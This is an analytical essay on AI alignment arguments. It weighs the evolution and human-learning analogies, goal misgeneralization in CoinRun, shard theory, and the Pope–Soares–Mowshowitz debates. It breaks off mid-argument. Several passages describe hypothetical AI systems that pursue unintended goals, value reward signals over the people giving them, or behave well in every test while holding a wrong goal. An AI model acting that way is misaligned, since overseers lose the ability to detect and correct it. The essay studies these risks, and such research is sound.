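# Rejecting evolution but accepting human learning as a guide to AI alignment: is it a double standard?

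## The two analogies and the charge of inconsistency

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of the argument over how hard the problem is concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so writers on every side draw analogies to existing cases. They constantly cite the evolution of the human species and the growth of a single person from infant to adult. Writers who think that aligning advanced AI is likely to be tractable (optimists, for short) tend to distrust the comparison with evolution and rely on the comparison with a person's learning. Writers who think alignment is likely to fail (pessimists) often do the reverse. The two labels refer only to views on that question. Critics suspect that people in both camps judge each analogy by whether they like its conclusion.

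Both analogies are comparisons with AI training, so a reader needs a rough idea of what training involves.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. The weights start out random and the network produces gibberish. Developers then feed it an enormous body of text from web pages, books and articles, and have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over and over. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the quantity to maximize as

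$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that actually appears at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1 at that position, while a model that gave it 0.01 scores about −4.6, so confident mistakes lower the score a lot. The sum is an example of a training objective, the quantity that a training process pushes a system to increase or reduce. The training program does this by gradient descent. It calculates which small change to each weight would improve the objective, adjusts all the weights a little in that direction, and moves on to the next batch of text.

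The resulting model can continue any text plausibly but makes an erratic assistant. Developers therefore tune it on thousands to millions of labelled examples that teach it to follow instructions, then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the answers are scored, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less so. The scores can come from human judgement or an automatic check. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual way of using human judgement, in which people rank the model's outputs and developers use those rankings to train a separate "reward model" that scores the answers. For automatic checks, *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes rule-based functions that compare the model's output with a reference answer, which works well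 for tasks such as maths problems.

Developers choose the data and the objective, and gradient descent finds weights that score well, but nobody writes a goal into the network. Many networks with different internal workings could score equally well on the same training data, and they might behave quite differently on other inputs.

### Goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still ran and jumped skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right, which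 in training had always led to the coin.

This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to give it. An agent that fell into the first pit would show ordinary incompetence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the distinction matters in practice. For an agent that plans ahead, a more accurate model of the world is a good way to fix incompetence, but if the agent's goal is wrong, it makes the agent better at achieving that goal.

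"Pursues" here describes the CoinRun agent's behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent feels a desire to reach the right-hand wall. Langosco and colleagues use the word when the agent earns little reward in the new setting and its behaviour fits an agent optimizing some reward better than a mechanism with no aim. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) extends the idea from reinforcement learning to any learning system, and also requires that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Statements about what an AI "wants" can usually be read in the same behavioural sense.

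According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills and a proxy, or stand-in goal, that goes along with the intended goal during training but separates from it later. Almost any complicated task meets both conditions. The outcome then depends on whether a given learner finds the proxy easier to learn than the intended goal, and there is little theory to predict this. *Institutional AI* (2026) still treats studies of this kind, on game-playing agents, as the most direct evidence that systems can acquire goals nobody specified. But an agent that plays a maze or platform game is far from a general intelligence, and humans are the obvious place to look for a closer case.

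### The evolution analogy

The evolution analogy is the argument that, as natural selection for reproduction produced humans who want other things, AI training may produce AIs that want something other than what they were trained for. In steps:

1. Natural selection shaped human beings by one standard: genes spread when they led to more surviving offspring, whether the carrier's own or those of relatives with the same genes.
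2. The resulting humans are very capable, yet few of them try to leave as many descendants as possible. They want food, sex, love and a great many other things, and they use contraception.
3. So a process that selects strongly for one thing can produce a capable agent that wants something else.
4. AI training also selects strongly for one thing, the training objective.
5. So AI training may produce a capable system whose goal is not the training objective.

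Natural selection has no intentions, so "standard" in the first step is shorthand for whatever made some genes more common than others. The parallel with CoinRun is otherwise close. Reproduction corresponds to the coin, and the enjoyment of sex and rich food corresponds to running right. Langosco and colleagues draw the comparison themselves, saying that a hard goal such as reproductive success is surrounded by proxies that are simpler to learn or are rewarded more often.

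Pessimists usually use the evolution analogy to do more than warn that proxies exist. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), Nate Soares imagines someone who has trained squirrels to reproduce well and is reassured by their success. Soares argues that the squirrels' not having invented birth control is no real evidence about what much cleverer squirrels would do. On this reading, the gap between the objective and the acquired goal stays hidden until the creature is capable enough to act on it, so good behaviour from today's models offers little reassurance. A pessimist character in Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024) defends the constant appeal to human evolution by saying that it is the only known case of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence.

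### The human-learning analogy

The human-learning analogy is the argument that AI training resembles a person's learning within one lifetime, so that human value formation is evidence about AI values. Its hopeful form runs:

1. A newborn comes with reward circuitry, the largely innate brain systems that mark experiences as good or bad and so steer learning. Compared with everything an adult knows and cares about, this circuitry is simple.
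2. Out of that circuitry and years of experience, most people grow into reasonably sociable adults who care about particular people and things.
3. So simple rewards, acting on a learner with the right experience, can yield values that others can live with.
4. AI training also shapes a learner through experience and reward.
5. So reward-based training can yield an AI with acceptable values.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a prominent version of this case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". Steven Byrnes, a critic of the essay, quotes its central passage in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Pope and Belrose observe that parents cannot inspect or edit a child's brain and must rely on role models, rewards and punishments. They find it striking how well such crude tools work, though they call the results "highly imperfect". They argue that developers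 have finer tools, writing, "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system." Byrnes doubts that parenting explains the results and attributes them mostly to evolved social drives. If he is right, the second step would still hold, but it would offer developers a different lesson.

The comparison is appealing because of the fourth step. One commenter on the 2026 forum post *The evolution argument sucks* lists the resemblances between the brain and the language model: both begin with partly random wiring, change by small local updates, learn from prediction as well as reward, and take in a great deal of language.

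The two arguments use different standards of success. In the evolution analogy, success means that humans ended up wanting what selection favoured. In the human-learning analogy, it means that adults turn out decent in other people's eyes, whether or not they want whatever sets off their reward circuitry. Plenty of decent people would refuse a drug that promised to stimulate that circuitry for the rest of their lives. So a person can depart from the "training signal" and still count as a success in this hopeful analogy.

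### The charge, in both directions

The complaint against the optimists is that they apply an objection to evolution but not to childhood. When a pessimist brings up evolution, the optimist answers that natural selection is nothing like gradient descent, because it is slow, it works on genes rather than directly on minds, and no engineer was watching. The optimist then cites children as grounds for hope. But children have bodies, evolved drives and families, which language models lack, and their brains do not learn by the procedure that trains a chatbot. If differing from AI training is enough to dismiss evolution, it should be enough to dismiss childhood too. An optimist who raises the objection only against evolution seems to have chosen the evidence to suit the conclusion.

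The same complaint applies in reverse to some pessimists, who accept the analogy to evolution but reject the one to human learning. Davis's pessimist admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but says, "I don't think the differences are relevant to the morals I draw." Yet the same pessimist rejects the comparison with children because a child inherits social instincts and grows up among people of roughly equal power, while an AI would have neither advantage. Those differences may matter, but natural selection is at least as different from a training run as childhood is, and a pessimist who dismisses the differences in one case should explain why they are decisive in the other.

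### What would count as a double standard

An argument from analogy infers that because two cases share certain features, an outcome seen in one will probably occur in the other. Its strength depends on whether the shared features caused the outcome. Pope's reply to Soares, posted under *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, rests on this principle. Pope holds that details peculiar to evolution explain what happened in evolution, and that the inference fails where machine learning lacks those details. This is the right kind of objection, whether or not it succeeds, but to be consistent, anyone who makes it must also ask which peculiarities of human beings explain why most of them turn out sociable.

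A double standard means counting an objection against one analogy while ignoring it against another to which it applies equally. Someone is guilty of it here only if three things are true:

- (a) they use both analogies for the same kind of conclusion;
- (b) the objection they raise against one applies equally to the other;
- (c) no relevant difference explains the unequal treatment, where a relevant difference is one that changes how likely the conclusion is.

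The requirement of a common conclusion matters because the two analogies, as set out above, do not conflict. It could easily be true both that training *may* produce the wrong goal and that it *can* produce acceptable values. Even *The evolution argument sucks*, which is hostile to the evolution analogy, accepts that evolution shows a mismatch between goals and selection criterion is possible. The disagreement begins when someone claims that training probably will produce the wrong goal. An optimist who rejects evolution as a forecast, and cites children only to show that a good outcome is possible, is consistent, because this is a weaker claim than the one pessimists base on evolution. To stay consistent while also treating childhood as a forecast, the optimist would have to judge it by the same standard they used to reject evolution.

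Whether an objection applies equally to both analogies depends on how it is stated. If "evolution is not gradient descent" counts against the evolution analogy, then "childhood is not gradient descent" counts against the human learning analogy too. The narrower objection that natural selection could influence minds only through genes does not apply to the brain's learning, which changes the brain directly. Many accusations of inconsistency in this debate rely on the broad objection when the person accused had the narrower one in mind.

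Suppose a woman is thinking of buying a used car but worries about the gearbox. Her cousin owns the same model, and its gearbox failed after three years. A neighbour also owns one, and it has run for ten years without trouble. The woman likes the car, so she looks for reasons to discount her cousin's experience. She finds three: the cousin's car is red, it is kept by the sea, and it tows a caravan every summer. Colour has no effect on a gearbox, and sea air causes rust but hardly affects gears. Towing does strain a gearbox, so if the neighbour never tows and she never will, she has good reason to trust the neighbour's report over the cousin's. If the neighbour tows a caravan too, the objection is sound but applies to both cars, and she has been inconsistent in counting it against only one. She can still ask her cousin whether a pram fits in the boot, because towing has no bearing on that.

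She easily found three differences and could have found thirty, because any two cars differ in endless ways. The same is true of any two learning processes, so a long list of ways in which evolution or childhood differs from AI training proves very little until someone connects one of them to the outcome in dispute.

Proving a double standard would not settle which analogy to give up. The inconsistent optimist could become consistent by taking evolution more seriously or childhood less seriously. *The evolution argument sucks* argues for dropping analogies altogether because researchers can now directly observe how trained AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations, but it still agrees to some extent with the worry that people usually use the evolution analogy to express.

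## What the optimists reject and what they rely on

The charge against the optimists rests mainly on a few texts that Quintin Pope wrote or co-wrote between July 2022 and December 2023, when he was a doctoral student at Oregon State University. Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), co-wrote the early ones, and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a group that studies language models, co-wrote the last.

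These texts appeal to human beings for different purposes, and the purpose decides how closely a brain has to resemble an AI for the argument to work. Flight makes a useful comparison. In an online discussion of the earliest essay, one of its defenders remarked that no bird can lift a ton, yet the aerodynamics of bird flight also work for machines that can. Someone who wants to build an aeroplane can use birds in three ways:

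- As a model. The builder studies how a wing produces lift and copies it. Applied to minds, this means working out how people come to value things and expecting an AI's values to form in the same way. It demands a lot of likeness, because whatever causes the result in people has to be present in the AI too.
- As an existence proof. Birds show that a thing heavier than air can fly, and people show that a mind can learn from reward and end up with decent values. AI training only has to be learning of the same broad kind, but the conclusion is modest: success is possible, at unknown odds.
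- As a contrast. A sparrow flies on seeds and muscle, so a builder with petrol and steel should be able to do better. Parents raise mostly decent children with crude tools, so developers with finer tools should do better still. Here brains and AIs can work quite differently. The argument fails if children have some hidden advantage that explains the parents' success.

### Diamonds and dogs

Turner wrote "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment" in July 2022 and credited Pope with the habit of thought behind it. The essay opens *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of online essays by Pope, Turner and colleagues. Some alignment researchers had been asking how anyone could build an AI that wants more diamond in the world, rather than more reports of diamond from its sensors. They started from AIXI, a mathematical idealization of a rational agent. Turner found this strange, since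 people who care about diamonds already exist. Something made those people care about diamonds, so a researcher who studies them knows that there is an answer to find, whereas nobody knows that about AIXI.

That is an existence proof. Turner also expected that the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would form its values much more as people do than as AIXI would. This begins to treat people as a model, though the comparison with AIXI sets a low bar. A commenter objected that almost nobody wants diamonds for their chemical makeup and that much of the demand for them comes from marketing. Turner could have used people who love their dogs as the example instead, but the objection does point to a weakness, because an existence proof depends on describing the success accurately.

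The defender who brought up birds was answering a worry that people are decent to each other only because they have similar amounts of power. The defender said nobody can rule out the mechanism carrying over to AIs until there is a detailed account of how anyone comes to care about others. That is fair, but without such an account, nobody can conclude that it will carry over either.

In August 2022, Pope's "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment" compared the two analogies as guides to how the standard that shapes a learner relates to the values the learner ends up with. He gave five reasons for thinking that human learning is more informative about this than evolution, including that natural selection acts on minds only indirectly and that there are billions of people to learn from but only one human species. He then roughly weighted his sources of evidence, giving about 60%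 to human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else, including economics, microbial ecology and results from existing AI systems. He said he had not thought very hard about the numbers, but he clearly ranked human learning above evolution.

Pope concluded that people's values have a lot in common with the experiences they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope thought it very unlikely that this person would wipe dogs out if given enormous power. His argument uses human learning as a model and addresses the question behind Soares's squirrels, which is whether a learner's goals persist as it becomes more capable. The essay therefore meets the first condition for a double standard, because Pope weighs both analogies as evidence for the same kind of conclusion.

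The essay also contains large qualifications. Pope said he was not claiming that human beings make alignment look easy, and he pointed out that people don't maximize their own reward. He also accepted that human minds are a tiny fraction of all possible minds, which "greatly limits the strength" of any conclusion about AI, but he thought evolution had the same problem in a worse form. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that he had shifted the weight he gave to different kinds of evidence "quite a lot" towards results from machine learning, because he had learned more about how deep learning works, but he gave no new figures.

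### How a child comes to value juice

Shard theory is Pope and Turner's account of where human values come from. It treats values as many context-dependent influences on decisions ("shards"), built up by past reward. Their main example is a baby who likes juice.

The theory gives genes a limited job. As Pope explained to AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, genes lay out the regions of the brain and wire in some simple behaviour, such as keeping the heart beating. They also supply reward circuitry that responds to simple signals such as sugar. For the most part they don't supply knowledge or preferences, which the child has to learn:

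1. The baby's brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense and corrects itself when it is wrong. Over time it builds up a picture of the world, with juice pouches in it.
2. The baby happens to drink some juice, and the sugar sets off its reward circuitry.
3. The brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that seem to have led to the reward, such as reaching for a pouch in plain view. Researchers call this credit assignment.
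4. The next time the baby sees a pouch, it is more likely to reach for it. Later it also gets juice by moving around to find the pouch, or by working out where the pouch might be, and the brain strengthens those habits too.
5. The baby now has a juice shard, a cluster of habits and thoughts that becomes active when juice seems attainable and pushes its decisions towards getting some.
6. Other rewards build other shards. When several are active at once, they compete to influence what the child does.

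Social values form in the same way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the theory, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates a friendship shard. Anything that reliably comes before a reward can also become rewarding. If a dog trainer always makes a certain sound before giving a treat, the sound alone eventually works as a reward.

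On this account, reward shapes what people want without becoming the thing they want. Someone with a friendship shard wants to see the friend and has no particular interest in the brain circuit that the friend's smile once set off. Pope thinks AI training works in much the same way, mostly through prediction, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning to steer the result. If he is right, an AI that earns reward by helping people should pick up many specific habits of helpfulness, and there is less reason to fear that it will care only about reward.

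*Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context resembles known kinds of learning such as conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences (roughly, the effect of higher-level thinking on simpler processes), which may make the learning of values less piecemeal than the theory suggests. Pope himself told AXRP that most of the theory's successes lie in explaining things people already knew, but he denied that it could explain every possible behavior. If people were nervous around very tall sunflowers, for instance, the theory could not explain it, because no inborn reward circuit has anything to do with tall sunflowers.

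Past reward can't explain the results of one experiment on rats. Experimenters sprayed extremely salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats ran away from the sprayer. The experimenters then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deficiency, and the rats immediately went to the sprayer looking for salt, although it had only ever given them unpleasant experiences. Pope thinks genes give the rats a detector that learns which things in their surroundings predict salt, along with a rule that makes those things attractive when the body runs short. For any human trait, his starting guess is that half comes from genes and half from the environment. He thinks the genes work mainly through reward circuitry and similar mechanisms, such as a baby's tendency to look at faces.

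This complicates using childhood as a model. If genes contribute that much, a developer has to copy their contribution, find a substitute for it or show that an AI can do without it. Pope offers a substitute for the salt rule. Developers can label training text as good or bad and later use the "good" label to switch the model towards good behaviour, much as the rat's genes switch it towards salt. But that parallel doesn't identify what, if anything, genes contribute to human kindness, which is what a developer hoping for a kind AI would most want to know.

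### The footnote

In April 2023 Pope wrote about the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and its alignment fails to keep up. His essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), later won a $50,000 first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. Pope's view of evolution had hardened since August 2022, when he allowed it 4% of the evidence. In a heading in the new essay, he wrote that the gap between human values and genetic fitness "provides no evidence for AI misalignment".

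Under that heading he repeats that comparisons with human learning are "much more informative", but he adds in a footnote that he doesn't consider human learning that informative. He writes that being more informative than evolution is "such a stupidly low bar" that human learning easily clears it.

This does help Pope against one version of the charge, that optimists throw out evolution and then treat childhood as solid evidence, because he regards childhood as weak evidence too. The August 2022 essay already contained the caveat about possible minds. But a double standard means unequal treatment, and in the footnote he still gives human learning more weight than evolution. If he cut his old weights to a tenth, human learning would count for 6% and evolution for 0.4%. Human learning would still count for fifteen times as much, and he would still have to show that his objections to evolution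 don't apply equally to the brain.

The footnote also fits poorly with what Pope told AXRP two months later. He said the best way to align an AI is to have it form values through a process as close as possible to the one that forms them in people. He compared the task to copying a painting. A photograph captures the visible image more exactly than any painter could, but a person who repaints the picture by hand may also get the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint partly right, without having known that they mattered. Since nobody can list everything that matters about human values, Pope would rather repeat the process than copy the result. This use of the human case requires a closer likeness between human learning and AI training than any other, because the benefit depends on the process really being the same.

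Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked why shard theorists weren't trying to recreate human childhood. Pope answered that current training already closely resembles the brain and most of the remaining differences probably don't matter. He also said that researchers lacked the computing power for such experiments and that some features of the brain are better left out. For example, a person can think about moral philosophy for a while and adopt a completely different morality without any outward sign, whereas GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, changed its weights only when developers trained it on inputs and outputs they could see.

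An engineer can reasonably keep the good parts of a design and drop the bad ones. But the painting example was meant to show that nobody knows which parts matter, and it is hard to believe that and also be confident about which parts of the brain an AI can do without.

Elsewhere in the interview, Pope said that deep learning is very hard to reason about by analogy, and he counted the brain's learning as a form of deep learning. This probably explains why he sees no inconsistency in his position. To him, a child's learning is an instance of deep learning, while evolution is only an analogy for it. Whether this distinction is justified depends on how similar the brain's learning is to gradient descent.

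### Parents with poor tools

By the autumn of 2023, Pope was using human upbringing mostly as a contrast. In his September essay "AI is centralizing by default", he worries that AIs will be so easy to control that governments and rich companies will be able to buy as much loyal intelligence as they like. He quickly dismisses the comparison with evolution, arguing that evolution's alarming outcomes had causes specific to it, and spends much longer comparing how people control one another with how developers control AIs.

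Parents, schools and propagandists can alter only a small part of what a person experiences, and must hope that the person learns the intended lesson from it. Developers choose all of an AI's data, decide how to reward each action and can test the trained system in millions of situations. They can also alter the network's internal workings directly. It would be illegal for an employer to do the equivalent to an employee by putting electrodes in their reward centres.

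None of this requires an AI to learn as a child does. A critic who points out that parents can't run gradient descent on a child supports Pope's argument. But the argument shows only that AIs are easier to control than people, which is reassuring about alignment only if people are fairly easy to shape.

Pope and Belrose supplied that premise in "AI is easy to control". Byrnes notes that the essay put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The essay's point that parents' crude tools work strikingly well combines the existence proof with the contrast.

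Mikhail Samin's *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) quotes further passages from the essay. In them, Pope and Belrose say that raising children or training pets seems much harder than training a friendly AI. They also argue that human values can't be very complex, because children have to learn them within a few years. This argument is about the values themselves, and the only likeness it requires between a child's brain and an AI is the ability to learn. Samin, who is much more worried, agrees that a smart AI would find human values easy to understand but denies that it would therefore care about them. He also quotes a line in which Pope and Belrose deny that people are "aligned to evolution" and refer readers to Pope's April essay. So the same essay rejects evolution as a guide to alignment and relies on children, as the alleged double standard describes.

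Their remark that "we are the innate reward system" sounds like a return to childhood as a model, and Byrnes wrote that he wasn't sure what it meant. In a comment under Byrnes's essay, Belrose, speaking only for herself, explained that developers directly update the AI's circuitry with "white box" methods, which use full access to the network's insides. She denied that the essay's arguments depend on future AIs resembling language models. She thought that even developers who could only write prompts would be better off than people trying to align other people, because the developers could run many controlled experiments. Read this way, the remark compares the developers' position with that of the reward circuitry, since both act directly on the learner, and makes only a weak claim of likeness between brains and AIs.

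The contrast still depends on the parents' tools being what makes children decent, which Byrnes disputes. Sam Marks, an AI researcher in the same discussion, agreed that developers have real advantages over parents and that evolution is a misleading analogy for many aspects of alignment, but found little reassurance in the human example. Many people get addicted to things, which to Marks looks like developing a drive to trigger their own reward circuitry. An AI could similarly come to value the press of the thumbs-up button over the happiness of the person pressing it. Marks also guessed that people learn to value cooperation partly because they have to deal with many others of similar ability. If the same process worked in AIs that dealt with many other AIs, they might end up caring about each other and not about people.

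## Testing the objections to the evolution analogy

Pope made his fullest case against the evolution analogy in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is probably the best-known pessimist about AI alignment, had used evolution as his main example of a training process that failed to instil its objective. Pope answered that such analogies "tell us roughly nothing about the difficulty of alignment in machine learning". His essays contain four main objections, each based on something true about evolution. But a difference between evolution and AI training supports his case only if it makes goal misgeneralization less likely in AI training than the human case would suggest.

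### Evolution could only shape the learner

Pope divides every learning system into three levels:

| What the level does | In a person | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Momentary brain activity | Momentary activity in the network |

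Children inherit their parents' genes but not the values their parents learned. Human values come from two levels of optimization. Evolution, the outer level, selects a learner's design and reward circuitry, and lifetime learning, the inner level, then forms the learner's values. Gradient descent works on the inner level, where an AI's values would be.

Evolution could therefore favour a value only by favouring brain circuitry that tended to produce it in the environment of the time. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at an unknown airport when all you can do is shape the fuselage before takeoff. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness (roughly, success in spreading one's genes), so none of them could want it, and selection had no such desire to strengthen. Pope thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if circuitry that evolved without the concept made people care about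 fitness once biologists had explained it. Developers are better placed, because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value before anyone starts to reward it for good behaviour.

A common reply puts the developers in evolution's place, since they write the code, choose the rewards and keep the changes that work. On this view, AI development has two levels after all. Pope has heard this often. Replying to a critic under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he treats it as an attempt to "rescue" the analogy, and he objects that programmers choose a learning method for very different reasons from those that led evolution to "choose" one. Programmers can look ahead, which evolution can't, but they still shape the AI's values only through data and rewards.

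CoinRun is a bigger problem for the objection because it shows that goal misgeneralization doesn't require two levels of optimization. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained had no evolutionary process above it. Gradient descent adjusted its weights directly, and it still learned to go right instead of going to the coin. Being able to change every weight isn't the same as being able to choose a goal, because each update strengthens whatever behavior led to the reward, and going right always led to the reward in training.

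The two levels do make the problem much worse, and they help explain why the gap between fitness and human desires is so wide. This is a relevant difference, and nobody should assume that the gap in an AI will be equally wide. I think the missing concept is the more important half of the objection. In the CoinRun agent's training, the coin was always at the end of the level, whereas millions of pages of text contain many cases in which, say, an honest answer displeases the listener. A model that can distinguish honesty from pleasing the listener may still adopt the wrong goal, but it at least has the concept of the right one.

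### Ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs

Pessimists often say, in machine learning terms, that evolution trained humans on the savannah and then deployed them in a world of supermarkets and contraceptives, where their behaviour no longer matched the objective. Pope thinks this misdescribes what happened, because someone born today has been learning in the modern world since birth and never lived on the savannah. He describes the modern human as "a fresh version of the same system" trained on different data.

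Goal misgeneralization concerns one trained system that meets a new situation. Treating the savannah as training and the city as deployment instead compares systems with different upbringings, which will usually differ more than a single system does when its surroundings change. Anyone who relies on this comparison will therefore expect AIs to be less stable than they are.

Yudkowsky's favourite example is ice cream, which has more sugar, salt and fat together than anything our ancestors ate. Pope doesn't see people's liking for it as a strange generalization, since reward creates the taste just as it creates a baby's liking for juice. His lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits that this isn't easy, because reinforcement learning often relies on learned reward functions that even their makers don't understand exactly. This is a large admission,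 because a reward model that favours confident answers may work well only until users ask questions the AI can't answer, just as rewarding sugar worked well until factories could produce it by the tonne. On Pope's account of ice cream, the difficulty lies in the reward rather than the learner, but developers still have to solve it.

Contraception fits Pope's description less neatly. American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960, and within a few years millions of women who had grown up without it were taking it. They had already formed their desires when it arrived, just as the CoinRun agent had already learned to go right when the researchers moved the coin. But the women's behavior conflicted with genetic fitness, which their brains had never learned to pursue, and not with anything their lifetime learning had rewarded. So Pope is right that the human record isn't a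 clean example of goal misgeneralization, but the gap between what evolution selected for and what people want still needs explaining.

The objection also creates a problem for optimists. Developers train each new flagship model from scratch, usually on different data. Someone who trusts the next model because the last one behaved well is reasoning from one training run to another, and the comparison between ancestral and modern humans is the right kind for that inference. Pope accepts that a new system trained on different data will behave differently, but considers this obvious. Mowshowitz found it worrying. If everything depends on the details of training, and developers will keep building more capable systems in new ways on new data, he asked, "How should this make us feel better about the situation and its likely results?"

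So Pope has found a relevant difference for predictions about a single model after release, but it is much less reassuring about a model that nobody has trained yet.

### What evolution adds once the brain is known

In his August 2022 essay Pope made a more abstract argument. Suppose you knew everything about a person's reward circuitry, the way their brain learns and the environment they grew up in. Learning about evolution as well would tell you nothing more about their values, because evolution influenced those values only through things you already know. Statisticians say that the nearer causes "screen off" the more distant one. In symbols,

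$$P(V \mid C, L, D, E) = P(V \mid C, L, D)$$

where $V$ is the person's values, $C$ the reward circuitry, $L$ the learning process, $D$ the environment and $E$ the evolutionary history. Eye colour works in the same way: to someone who has a child's complete genome, the parents' genomes reveal nothing further about which eye-colour genes the child carries. Pope concluded that researchers should study how circuitry and experience produce values, and mostly leave evolution out of it.

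The equation is correct, but a similar one holds for AI. Once developers have fixed the code, the data and the rewards, their intentions have no further influence on the result. Pope himself describes this chain in his answer to Mowshowitz, from programmers to training conditions to the finished system's alignment, and he is baffled that anyone would expect alignment to come from anywhere else. But the alignment problem is about whether the finished system matches what the programmers intended.

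When a selecting process shapes final values through an intermediate step, a mismatch between the process and the values is some evidence about such chains in general, even if the intermediate step fully explains the mismatch. Similarly, when a diplomat speaks through an interpreter, what the listeners understand depends entirely on the interpreter's words, and the diplomat's intentions add nothing once those words are known. The diplomat could still learn something about the risks of using interpreters from a record of listeners misunderstanding.

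Besides, nobody has a complete description of human reward circuitry. As long as $C$ is partly unknown, $E$ remains informative. For example, our descent from social primates is a reason to expect inborn social drives, even before anyone has located them in the brain.

Screening off is therefore not a reason to treat evolution and AI training differently, because both have the same structure. It is a good guide to where to look for mechanisms, but the equation can't show whether the brain's mechanisms resemble those of AI training.

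### Nobody was correcting us

Developers can change what a model learns from, and undo a misplaced reward, while training is still under way. Natural selection could not make either correction during a person's childhood. If a young hunter was developing a taste for something useless, he could end up with fewer descendants, but selection could reduce that tendency only in later generations.

AI developers also have a better optimization method than natural selection. In a comment defending "AI is easy to control", Pope explains that the essay's "white box" argument was about optimization methods and had almost nothing to do with understanding a network's internal workings. A black-box method uses only the whole system's performance, much as selection depends only on who leaves descendants. Gradient descent is a white-box method because it works on the individual weights. Pope says this gives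 more control even to someone who doesn't know how the network works.

Developers can correct goal misgeneralization when they see it. A developer who watches an agent run past the coin it was trained to collect can scatter coins around the training levels. But if the developer tests only levels with the coin at the far right, the agent will seem to work perfectly and the problem will go uncorrected. Soares raised the same worry with his example of the squirrels.

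Mowshowitz adds that evolution does supervise us to some extent. Celibate religious communities, for example, stay small because their members have no children to replace them. This pressure has never been enough to keep human culture devoted to reproduction, and he thinks it works less well now that culture changes faster than generations pass. His example suggests that supervision isn't enough if it can't keep up with changes in what it supervises.

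Of the four objections, this one describes the difference that matters most in practice. Correction should remove many wrong goals that evolution would have left in place. But it is almost useless against a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour in every test, which is the case pessimists fear most.

### A billion updates per generation

Pope's best-known figures come from *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which addresses a related dispute. He assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, so a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. In most species, nearly all of this learning is lost when the animal dies, but human culture preserved some of it. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned passed into culture, culture would advance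 about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

He uses this to explain why human abilities rose so suddenly. AI developers have no comparable reserve, because they already put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep what it produces. He cites a two-level machine-learning method whose inner process used 10 to 40 times more computing power, far less than a billion times. Later research got about the same performance after removing almost all of that inner computation.

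These figures are evidence about how suddenly AI might become more capable. They are very weak evidence about what goals it will have, since a system could acquire a bad goal slowly or a good one quickly. The two questions are connected only because developers have less time to notice and correct a wrong goal if abilities jump suddenly.

### The exploding cars

Pope claims more generally that once we know why something happened in evolution, and that the cause is absent from AI development, we should stop citing evolution altogether. In his parable, someone warns engineers who are trying to build reliable cars that cars made by a firm called EVO-Inc. sometimes explode. The engineers investigate and find that insane space clowns run the firm and have been using landmines as hubcaps. Pope says other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this, except not to take advice from clowns, and shouldn't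 infer a general "explodeyness" that threatens all carmakers.

Mowshowitz replied that this standard would rule out most arguments from historical comparison. Any two episodes differ in some of their causes, yet people still learn about wars, bubbles and epidemics from earlier ones. He also thought the parable worked against Pope. If a firm had put landmines on its wheels and still come to dominate the market, that would help people judge whether carmakers can be trusted to avoid obvious dangers.

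Pope answered that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other, and gave the example of dust on his pillow and North Korea's nuclear programme. Mowshowitz agreed about that example but denied that evolution and AI are that unrelated.

Pope's use of probability makes the disagreement clearer. Let $O$ be the observation that humans ended up wanting things other than fitness, and let $G$ be the hypothesis that learners generally end up with goals other than the one they were selected for. How strongly $O$ supports $G$ depends on the ratio

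$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(O \mid \text{not } G)}$$

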